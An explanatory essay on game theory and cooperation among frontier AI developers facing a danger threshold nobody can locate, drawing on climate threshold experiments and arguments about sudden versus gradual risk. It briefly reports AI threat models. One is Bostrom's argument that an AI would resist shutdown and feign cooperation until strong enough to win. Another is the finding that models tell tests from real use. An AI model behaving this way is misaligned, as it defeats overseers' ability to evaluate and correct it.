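# Cooperation against AI risks whose danger threshold is unknown

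## The problem: cooperating to avoid a danger nobody can locate

Frontier AI refers to the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the systems that people build around them. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop these models, and both the companies and their governments expect large gains from making the models more capable. Many people in these companies and governments also think that a capable enough system could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control, but nobody knows how capable it would have to be. Each developer therefore has a reason to keep improving its models, but also a reason to fear that someone will build one capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

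Amodei (2026), who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, expects in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The same essay lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. Governments have their own reasons to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

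A catastrophe would hit the winner of an AI race along with the loser. For this reason, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat loss of control over a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, as a public cost. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) explain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that this shared danger may not make everyone careful, because a firm thinking of easing off may expect its competitors to keep going at full speed. That worry persists even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slowdown in September 2026, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

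Countries that agree on little else about AI agree that nobody knows where the danger point is. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Chinese and Western experts prepared together, concludes that people still understand too little about the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. Testing does not solve this problem, and a developer could pass the danger point without noticing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which means that testers could miss a dangerous capability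 before release.

### Some terms from AI policy

People disagree about which AI systems count as frontier AI. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by what systems can do and sets no fixed figure for their size, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. Other definitions rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute is only an indirect guide to what a model can do.

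A capability evaluation directly tests what a model can do, before or after release. In one common design, called an uplift study, researchers give some people access to the model and others only the ordinary internet, then compare how well the two groups do on a task.

In a company safety framework, a developer states what precautions it will take once its models reach certain levels of capability. Most frameworks take the form of if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most of these efforts remain voluntary.

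### Two games that look alike

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of its standard games fit the AI problem, and how hard it is to cooperate against an unknown danger depends on which of them the developers are playing.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between holding back and racing. The numbers show how much each developer values the result, with A's number first. They come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to set out the view of people who favor racing and stress that only the ranking of the numbers matters.

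| No shared loss | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects are questioned separately. Each does better by informing on the other, but both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Here, if B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

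Trust does not help here, because A gains by racing even if it fully believes B's promise to hold back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome that neither player can improve on by changing course alone.

Now add one rule: if either developer races, a disaster costs both of them 2. Everything else stays the same.

| Shared loss of 2 if anyone races | B holds back | B races |
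|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing, because A's racing alone causes the disaster. If B races, the disaster happens anyway, and A gets 0 by racing but −2 by holding back, because A then loses the race as well. So there are two stable outcomes, both players holding back and both racing, and both prefer the first. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does.

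Cooperation can still fail. With these numbers, A should hold back only if A thinks the chance that B will hold back is better than two in three. A developer who would gladly cooperate may race only because it doubts the other side will hold back. Talks, inspections and a record of kept promises can reduce that doubt. In the prisoners' dilemma table, no level of confidence is high enough, because A is better off racing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

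### What not knowing does to the game

In the coordination table, racing by one developer is certain to cause the disaster. This would be the case if the developers were right at a danger threshold whose location everyone knew. Suppose instead that A's racing causes the disaster only with some probability *p*. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and an average of 4 − 2*p* by racing. Holding back is now better for A only if *p* is above one half. Below that, A is back in a prisoners' dilemma, even though the disaster is just as bad as before.

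For a disaster of size *L*, the condition for holding back is

*p* × *L* > 1

where 1 is what A gains by racing while B holds back. The probability that counts is the *extra* chance of disaster that A's own decision adds. A developer may believe that AI is very dangerous overall and still think that its own next model adds almost nothing to the danger.

If A puts the loss at 100 instead of 2, the break-even point is a 1% chance of that loss, so a developer who takes extinction seriously might need little persuading to hold back. Not knowing where the danger lies wrecks cooperation only when each step seems to add too little risk, given the size of the loss, to be worth giving up. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) used laboratory games modeled on climate negotiations and found that groups nearly always avoided a catastrophe when they knew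 where it began and nearly always failed when they did not.

Writers on AI disagree about which game the developers are in, mostly because they disagree about the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoners' dilemma, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and that the winner may not be able to dominate the others. They therefore cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 and of mutual racing from 2 to 1. They point out that racing is then no longer strictly better. It is still never worse, because a developer whose rival holds back gets 3 whatever it does, and one whose rival races does better to race. These payoffs are on the border between a prisoners' dilemma and a coordination game, and a little more fear of disaster would make the game a coordination game. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*,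 are more confident, and hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

Roussel and colleagues derive both games from one model. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, then vary how bad the catastrophe is compared with the value of winning safely. When both states rate it as bad enough, each prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race but fears pausing alone, which is a coordination game. When they rate it lower, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the two are close in the race. The 15% figure is uncertain because it rests on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Whatever the true risk, states in the model act on the danger they perceive, so if the danger is real but they doubt it, they will play the prisoners' dilemma.

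### Stopping at the same place

Suppose two developers each want to hold back if the other does. They still have to agree on where to stop. The limit could be, for example, an amount of training compute, a score on some test, or a particular skill that no model should have. If each developer picks its own limit, one will think the other is cheating.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people solve this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth stood out, and each student could expect the stranger to see that it did, even though it was no better a place to meet than many others. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.

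A danger threshold that everyone knew would be an excellent focal point, because nobody would need to argue for stopping just short of it. Round numbers and bright-line prohibitions can also serve, though there is less reason to choose them. But a focal point only helps people who already want to end up in the same place, like two strangers trying to meet in New York. A developer in a prisoners' dilemma gains by continuing while the other stops.

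### A fact and a choice

A *danger threshold* is the level of AI capability at which catastrophe would follow. It is a fact about the world, even if nobody ever discovers it. An *agreed line* is a limit that people choose and announce. It may be near the danger threshold, far below it, or beyond it.

The two are easy to confuse because people who work on AI policy use the word "threshold" for both. Laws contain compute thresholds and company frameworks contain capability thresholds, all of which are agreed lines or candidates for one. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares setting such a line to deciding how many hot days make a heatwave, which is a matter of human choice. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulators could draw on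 long experience of aircraft, but they still had to decide how safe was safe enough, and experts whom the OECD helped convene described such decisions as "laden with value judgements". The same experts noted that frontier AI has little record of past accidents to draw on.

Choosing a limit for AI therefore takes a lot of guesswork. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out a method for deriving common limits from the harm that experts expect. The method produces a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though with important uncertainties about the figures. For biological weapons, it still lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much AI would help at each stage of an attack. Political proposals are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, as Constantin (2026) reported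 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, but they had not discovered a danger threshold on which to base those limits.

The danger threshold is a fact, but better safeguards may raise it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research advances. An agreed limit that was prudent one year could therefore be needlessly strict a few years later. Setting the limit above the danger threshold is worse, because every developer can comply and the catastrophe still happens.

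A known danger threshold would show all developers who want to avoid disaster where to stop, and it would make going further bad for whoever did it. An agreed line can clearly show them where to stop. Making it bad to go further is harder, because announcing a limit doesn't change the 4 in the prisoners' dilemma table. Either the developers must believe that real danger lies close behind the line, or crossing it must leave the developer who does so worse off, perhaps through a penalty or because the others stop holding back too. The second option requires that they can tell when somebody has crossed. Under those conditions, can an agreed line serve the same purpose as a threshold that nobody can find?

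## What the climate experiments found

Long before AI developers faced the same problem, climate negotiators had to pick a limit without knowing the danger threshold. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments endorsed keeping global warming below 2 degrees Celsius, but the emission cuts they pledged were almost certain to miss that goal. Barrett and Dannenberg wanted to explain why countries agreed on a danger to avoid and then acted as if it did not exist. They thought the reason might be *threshold uncertainty*, where countries know the range in which the threshold lies and the odds of each value, but not the threshold itself.

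### A game about avoiding a shared loss

For their 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and randomly assigned them to groups of ten. Each group played a collective-risk game, in which each member risks a large loss unless the group contributes enough in total. The instructions did not mention climate change, so that the students' opinions about it would not affect their play.

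Each player received €11 to spend on poker chips for a joint project. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and stood for ordinary cuts in emissions. The other ten cost €1 each and stood for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, much as every ton of avoided emissions slightly slows warming for everybody. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could end up owing money.

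After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for real. Every player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, but they were not binding. The players then chose their contributions at the same time.

Ten groups played each of four versions. In one, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. In another, they knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, they knew the loss, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the last, they knew neither. After everyone had contributed, a spinning wheel on the computer screen picked the unknown numbers, with every value in the range equally likely.

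| What the players faced | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that escaped the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold 100 to 200, loss €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold 100 to 200, loss €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

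Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 reached it. The other two each failed because one player gave far less than pledged. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold reached it. Sixteen of them contributed too little to have any chance, and the other four had chances of 7% to 20% but were unlucky with the wheel.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation in the experiments. People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be might therefore still cooperate to prevent it, if they all think it would be bad enough to be worth preventing and know the threshold that triggers it.

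### Why a known threshold works

Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players contribute 15 chips each. The tenth player can reach the threshold with ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for a total of €6. Contributing nothing would save that €6 but lose €0.75 in returns from the chips and €15 when the group fell short, so the player is €9.75 better off contributing.

But if the other nine contribute nothing, the tenth player cannot reach 150 alone. Each chip then costs the player at least €0.10 and returns only €0.05, so the best choice is to give nothing too. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, everybody giving 15 and nobody giving anything.

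Talking helps players reach the better outcome. In an earlier collective-risk game by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), players could not communicate and often missed a known threshold. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) let players of a similar game exchange pledges, and groups coordinated much better. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the known threshold of 150 chips also gave the ten players an obvious focal point of 15 chips each. More than half of those who knew both the threshold and the loss contributed exactly that amount.

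Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Once the group has 100 chips, each further chip raises its chance of reaching the threshold by one percentage point. Let *b* be the €0.05 that each chip pays to every player, *X* the loss of €15 and *W* the width of the range, 100 chips. To the person who gives it, one more chip is worth

*b* + *X*/*W* = 0.05 + 15/100 = €0.20

The other nine players benefit just as much, so with *N* = 10 players the chip is worth ten times that to the group:

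*N* × (*b* + *X*/*W*) = 10 × 0.20 = €2.00

By this stage the group needs expensive chips, which cost €1 each. Each one leaves the group as a whole €1 better off but the player who pays for it €0.80 worse off. If all ten players gave all 20 of their chips, each would finish with €30, compared with €16 if nobody gave anything. But every player would do better still by keeping the expensive chips and letting the others pay.

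If everyone keeps their expensive chips, giving the cheap ones is not worthwhile either. Ten players with ten cheap chips each can contribute at most 100, the bottom of the range of possible thresholds, so cheap chips alone do not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Giving a cheap chip costs a player €0.10 and returns €0.05 to that player. The only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, which makes the game a prisoners' dilemma even though the loss from catastrophe is as large as before.

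The term *X*/*W* corresponds to *p* × *L* in the example of the two AI developers, with *p* replaced by a one-percentage-point change in risk. When the threshold is known and the group is one chip short, that last chip prevents the whole €15 loss. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of a hundred chips, each chip in that range reduces the expected loss by only €0.15, so no single chip seems worth its price.

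The same arithmetic explains why uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. A loss between €10 and €20 averages €15, so on average the players faced the same incentive as before. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was larger than the €5.25 that a player could gain, net of lost returns, by contributing nothing while the other nine did their share.

### How much uncertainty is too much

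If *c* is the price of an expensive chip, giving one is in the giver's own interest when

*b* + *X*/*W* ≥ *c*

which is the same as

*W* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*) = 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

If the range is narrower than this width, the players are in a coordination game and can all contribute without anyone being tempted to stop, but if it is wider, they are in a prisoners' dilemma. The number of players does not affect this width, because each player compares only their own cost and benefit.

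In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether people behave differently on the two sides of this line. They kept the average threshold at 150 and changed only the width of the range. They reused the groups from 2012 for the known threshold and the widest range, and had 300 new students play with ranges in between. The second column of the table below gives the value of an expensive chip to its giver, calculated from the formula. Players kept a pledge if they contributed at least as much as they had promised.

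| Possible thresholds | Value of a €1 chip to its giver | Average total contributed | Players who kept their pledge | Result for the ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | €15.05 if it completes the total | 151 | 98% | 8 escaped |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 80% | 4 were safe, 6 had a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | 55% | None had any chance |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | 46% | None had any chance |
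| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | 18% | 1 had a 7% chance |

The big drop in contributions comes between a threshold range 10 chips wide and one 20 chips wide, as the formula predicts. Contributions fell by 36 chips on average, even though the two ranges look similar. When the range was 145 to 155, even the least generous group contributed enough for a 30% chance of avoiding the danger. When it was 140 to 160, the most generous group contributed 139 chips, one fewer than it needed for any chance.

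Behavior changed less sharply than the theory implies. In theory, players facing wide ranges should have given nothing, but they gave between about half and three quarters of the average threshold, and gave less as the range widened. With narrow ranges, only four of ten groups made themselves completely safe. This may be partly because ten people cannot split 155 chips evenly, so some had to give 16 and others 15, with no obvious way to decide who. With only ten groups in each version, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between narrow and wide ranges is far too large to be due to chance.

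Trust fell at the same point, between range widths of 10 and 20. Asked whether they had trusted the others to keep their pledges, 47% of players with a width of 10 answered "very much", compared with 27% of those with a width of 20. The share who felt strongly betrayed rose from 14% to 30%. It was back down to 16% for the widest range, where Barrett and Dannenberg think players had expected little from one another to begin with.

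Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from a width of 100 to 20 raised contributions by half, but no group avoided catastrophe. Narrowing it from 20 to 10 gave every group a chance of avoiding it. Researchers who study warning signs hope to narrow the range in the real world, including Hurlstone, White and Newell in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. But a warning could be accurate and still leave the range too wide to change what anybody does.

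### An uncertain danger compared with none

Groups with an uncertain threshold failed, but they still gave more than the theory implied. The danger may have led them to give more, or people may give about that much in any prisoners' dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, had another 100 students play the same game without a threshold. The chips still paid €0.05 to everyone, but the group faced no large loss if it gave too little.

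Groups facing no threshold contributed 49 chips on average, compared with 77 for groups facing an uncertain threshold and 151 for groups facing a known one. The uncertain threshold thus raised contributions by 28 chips, a statistically significant difference. Barrett and Dannenberg had expected an increase because players had more to gain from cooperating. Full cooperation left each player €14 better off than no cooperation when the threshold was uncertain, compared with €4 without a threshold.

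For the climate, those extra chips would mean somewhat slower warming, but they did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe because 77 chips is well below the bottom of the range. About a quarter of the players facing the uncertain threshold gave at least one expensive chip, but only two out of a hundred gave all of theirs.

Players who faced the danger were also less likely to keep their promises. They pledged about 16 chips each, compared with 11 in the game without a threshold, but only 18% gave at least what they had pledged, compared with 33%. The threat of catastrophe seems to have increased pledges a lot but contributions only a little.

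### Not knowing even the odds

In the games described so far, the players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. People rarely know the odds of real dangers so precisely. *Ambiguity* means that people do not know how likely each possible threshold is, which is closer to the position of AI developers.

Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, studied ambiguity with a different game. Six players each started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. After every round they saw what the others had given. If the group's total ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. The players could propose a group total before the first round and again before the sixth.

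Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values, from zero to €240 in steps of €20. For the ambiguous version, the researchers had a student in another room distribute 52 balls among the 13 values however they liked, without telling the student what the balls were for. A ball drawn at the end of the session set the threshold. Until then, neither the players nor the researchers knew the odds.

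| What the players knew | Average first proposal | Average total contributed | Lowest and highest totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold €120 | €122 | €121 | €120 and €126 |
| Odds of each threshold | €124 | €101 | €58 and €122 |
| Range of thresholds only | €123 | €83 | €26 and €118 |

All ten groups that knew the threshold reached it. Average contributions were lower in groups that knew only the odds, and lower still in groups that did not know the odds, although all three sets of groups had proposed nearly the same target.

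Groups that knew the odds gave €101 on average, down from €121, but this was close to the €100 that was best for the group as a whole with 13 equally likely thresholds. A player who has given away most of the €40 has little left to protect, so it makes no sense for a group to pay for protection against the highest thresholds. Purely selfish players would have given no more than €40 in total.

These groups did far better than those in Barrett and Dannenberg's uncertain game, perhaps because players could see what the others gave and respond. Many people are willing to contribute if enough others do. Unlike a single simultaneous choice, ten small rounds let players risk little while they find out whether the others will contribute.

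The further fall from €101 to €83 is weaker evidence than the averages suggest. An earlier version of the paper, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), reported that a difference this large would appear by chance almost one time in five. In that version, groups whose possible thresholds clustered around €120 gave €99 on average when they knew the odds and €84 when other participants had altered the odds in ways they could not see. Neither comparison is conclusive, but in both, average contributions were lower when groups did not know the odds. Later evidence is mixed. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews earlier experiments, some of which found that groups did worse without known odds, while others found no significant effect.

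Ambiguity seemed to make groups less predictable. One group gave €26 in total after putting in €6 in the first round, and another gave €118 after starting with €14. Without a known threshold, groups that started well tended to continue well, and those that started badly seldom recovered. Groups that knew the threshold could start slowly and still catch up, because they knew exactly how much more they needed. Afterwards, 40% of the players facing ambiguity said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% of those with a known threshold.

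### Why targets did not hold

Players in these experiments had no trouble naming a target. In the 2012 game, where the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, players proposed an average group target of 166, but groups pledged a total of 158 and contributed 77. Even contributing 166 would have left a group with a 34% chance of catastrophe. Only a total of 200, which 29% of players proposed, guaranteed safety.

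Players explained their pledges differently in the two kinds of game. When the threshold and the loss were both known, 71% said they pledged mainly to tell the others what they would give or to build trust. When the threshold was uncertain, only 24% gave that reason, and 66% said they were trying to get others to give more. Many proposed less than 200 because they thought a lower target would be more realistic or more persuasive. Asked for the main reason behind their own contributions, 30% mentioned distrust or resignation, 24% said they were maximizing their own payoff, and a third said that the chips they gave were cheap or that they were compromising between their own interest and the group's.

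These students do not seem to have been less honest than the others or to have misunderstood the odds. The researchers had assigned students to the games at random, and those who faced an uncertain threshold were about as trusting of other people in general as those who knew it. When asked to guess the threshold before the wheel turned, they guessed 151 on average, almost exactly the middle of the range. People who disliked risk also played no differently from people who did not mind it.

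Falling one chip short cost players much less when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold of 150, ten players know to give 15 chips each, and each of them loses €15 if the total is 149. A group with an uncertain threshold can agree on an equally clear target, such as 160, with each player pledging 16 chips. But if one player holds back a single expensive chip, the total falls to 159 and the risk of catastrophe rises by one percentage point. That player saves €1 and gives up €0.20. Everyone else can make the same calculation, so everyone has a reason to doubt that the others will keep their word.

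The agreed target gives people a shared expectation, but missing it does not bring the penalty that a known danger would. Barrett and Dannenberg write that "Mother Nature" enforces cooperation when the threshold is known, and they conclude that countries should worry less about agreeing on a target than about how to enforce it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets, but the United States stayed out and Canada later left.

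Their example of a treaty that did better is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Its members restrict trade with countries that do not take part. Once enough countries have joined, staying out costs a country more than it saves, so each country wants to be in as long as the others are. That turns a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game without anyone having to know where the danger begins. In the game with the widest range, a player lost €0.80 by giving an expensive chip, so a fine of just over €0.80 for each missing one would have had the same effect. None of these experiments included such a fine, and enforcing one would have required somebody to see who was falling short and make them pay.

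Targets may still have helped. Among the groups with uncertain thresholds in the ambiguity study, a first proposal that was €1 higher was associated with about €0.66 more in contributions after the first round, while an extra €1 given in the first round was associated with more than €5 in additional later contributions. Dannenberg and colleagues read this as a sign that players trusted costly actions more than free proposals. But groups with more generous members may also have given more throughout, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

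Some climate researchers think it is a mistake to organize policy around thresholds. According to *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024), deeply uncertain tipping points are a poor way to prompt action or set goals, and talking about them leads people to mistake limits like 2 degrees for properties of the climate. A government that makes this mistake could think that the physical consequences of crossing the limit are penalty enough, and see no need to arrange another.

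### What students and small stakes can show

These experiments are good at showing cause and effect because, within each comparison, Barrett and Dannenberg randomly assigned students to versions of the game that differed in little except what the players knew about the threshold. When groups that know the threshold nearly always succeed and groups that don't nearly always fail, the missing knowledge is the likely cause.

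The experiments are much less useful for predicting how often governments or companies would fail. The students were anonymous equals who chose once, for a few euros, and could not punish anyone or build a reputation. Governments and companies differ in size and wealth, and they deal with each other for years, which gives them more ways to enforce agreements but also more to quarrel about.

People whose living depends on a shared resource may behave differently from students. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) ran a game with 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast (*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*). Groups of four shared an imaginary stock of 50 fish, could talk to one another, and earned about 14 US cents for each fish they caught. In some groups, a climate event slowed the fish's reproduction whenever the stock fell below 28. Some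 other groups knew that such an event had a 50% chance of happening in each round, and the rest knew only that the chance was between 10% and 90%.

All of these fishers took less than fishers who faced no such event, and cooperation did not break down. Rocha and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that uncertainty destroys cooperation. But the critical stock was 28 fish in every version, and the fishers' uncertainty was about whether the event would happen. That makes them more like the students who knew the threshold but were unsure about the loss, and who also cooperated.

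The size of the stakes affects each player's best choice, whoever the players are. Barrett and Dannenberg chose a loss of €15 and a range of 100 chips, which make giving nothing the best choice. A larger loss moves the line between this kind of game and a coordination game. At €95, a range of 100 chips would fall exactly on the line, and with any larger loss the 2012 game, in which all ten groups failed, would have been a coordination game. The economist Michael McBride reached a similar conclusion in theoretical work that Dannenberg and colleagues discuss: more uncertainty can even increase contributions when what people stand to gain is valuable enough. No player in Magdeburg could have lost €95, because each started with only €31. These experiments did not test how people behave when the range is wide but the loss is enormous compared with the cost of preventing it.

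## Whether catastrophic AI risk has a sharp threshold

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the students in Magdeburg knew there was a threshold, even when they did not know where it was. AI developers cannot be sure that one exists. Catastrophe might become likely once models reach a certain level of capability, but the risk might also rise gradually with each improvement, in which case there is no danger threshold.

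If there is one danger threshold, the chance of catastrophe stays near zero until AI capability reaches it, then jumps. If every improvement in capability adds a little risk, the chance rises smoothly. If there are several separate dangers, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons and AI escaping human control, each may have its own threshold, so the chance could rise in several jumps.

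### What each shape does to incentives

Suppose two developers take 50 turns each at improving their models. Each improvement earns its developer 1, and both would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 80% by the hundredth improvement, and both developers know exactly how it rises.

If all of the risk arrives with the 60th improvement, the developer that makes it gains 1 and expects to lose 80. Neither developer wants to make that improvement unless it is sure the other will do so anyway. This is a coordination game in which the obvious place to stop is just before the 60th improvement.

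If the risk rises evenly, each improvement adds 0.8 percentage points to it. The developer who makes the improvement gains 1 and has an expected loss of 0.8, so it is always better off continuing. The other developer also has an expected loss of 0.8, which the first has no selfish reason to count. After 100 improvements, each developer has gained 50 and expects to lose 80. Both knew from the beginning that they would do better never to start. Perfect knowledge does not help them, because they face a prisoners' dilemma at every turn.

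A smooth rise thus gives a selfish player the same incentives the students had when their threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, even though there is no hidden threshold. Research can narrow the range in which a hidden threshold could lie, but a smooth rise has no such range.

A smooth rise in risk can still be steep enough to make developers stop. If the same 80 points of risk arrived over 20 improvements, each would carry an expected loss of 4 for its developer, and both developers would want to stop before the risk began to rise. Even with the evenly spread risk, they would stop if they put the loss above 125 instead of 100.

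If the risk rises in steps, the developers would stop at the first step that would do them more harm than good, and could move on once somebody had found a way to remove that danger. But they may disagree about which steps exist. A developer who worries mainly about biological weapons and one who worries mainly about losing control of AI would want to stop at different places, so they might need to agree on several limits.

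### Arguments for a sudden jump

Many of the best-known writers on AI risk expect an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, to come as a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive view and associates it mainly with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) adds Eliezer Yudkowsky, Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, among others.

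Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. Whether such a system causes a catastrophe would then depend on whether people could stop it, and a slight difference in its strength could decide that. A system that understood this might also cooperate until it was strong enough to win, so there could be little warning.

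AI that does AI research could also produce a jump. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of capability takes a year. If better AI makes each doubling take 20% less time than the last, the next ten doublings take about three and a half years. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer, because the easy discoveries run out, the next ten take about 31 years. A fairly small change in how much AI progress speeds up further progress could thus determine whether capability growth slows down or accelerates rapidly.

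The most direct evidence on this feedback comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. The assessment concludes that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports these conclusions.

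A doubling of speed may not lead to an explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI provides more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that better AI increases research labor much more than he had believed. How much that labor adds to the total effort is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow them down later. He now considers an explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

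The risk from biological weapons could have a threshold for a simpler reason. Someone who can complete all but one stage of making a weapon still has no weapon. A model that helps with the missing stage could therefore do far more harm than a slightly weaker model that helps with all the others.

### Arguments for a gradual rise

Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive view with an *accumulative* one, which she defends as a neglected possibility. On this view, AI causes many smaller harms, such as disinformation, security breaches, mass surveillance and job losses. Together they weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor on its own.

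In this story, society collapses suddenly, but the risk of collapse builds gradually. As society becomes more fragile, smaller and more common shocks are enough to bring it down, so the chance of collapse in any year rises. People living through the collapse might look for the AI model that caused it, but no particular model would have crossed a danger threshold.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that might not include a dramatic event. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Workers have received about 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AI can do nearly all of their work, governments could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to voters. The paper compares such governments to those of oil states, which depend less on taxing their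 citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

People might remain rich and keep the right to vote while losing the power to change anything. In the worst case, they could no longer afford food or energy because AI systems would outbid them for land and other resources. All of this could happen without a jump in capability or an AI that plans to seize power. Each firm hands more decisions to AI to avoid losing business to firms that do, so the firms face another prisoners' dilemma.

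Jedlička doubts that people would let a gradual AI catastrophe happen. He argues that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the strikes, political movements and laws through which people have resisted technologies they disliked. He also thinks that fear of advanced AI could set off a sudden social conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Both sides rely mostly on historical comparisons, and no earlier technology could replace people in nearly every kind of work.

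The risk from misuse can also grow smoothly as a model gains users. Suppose each user of a dangerous model has a one in ten billion chance of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. With one billion users, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% a year, and with two billion it is about 18%. Because the model is equally capable in both cases, a limit on capability would not stop this growth, though a limit on who can use the model might.

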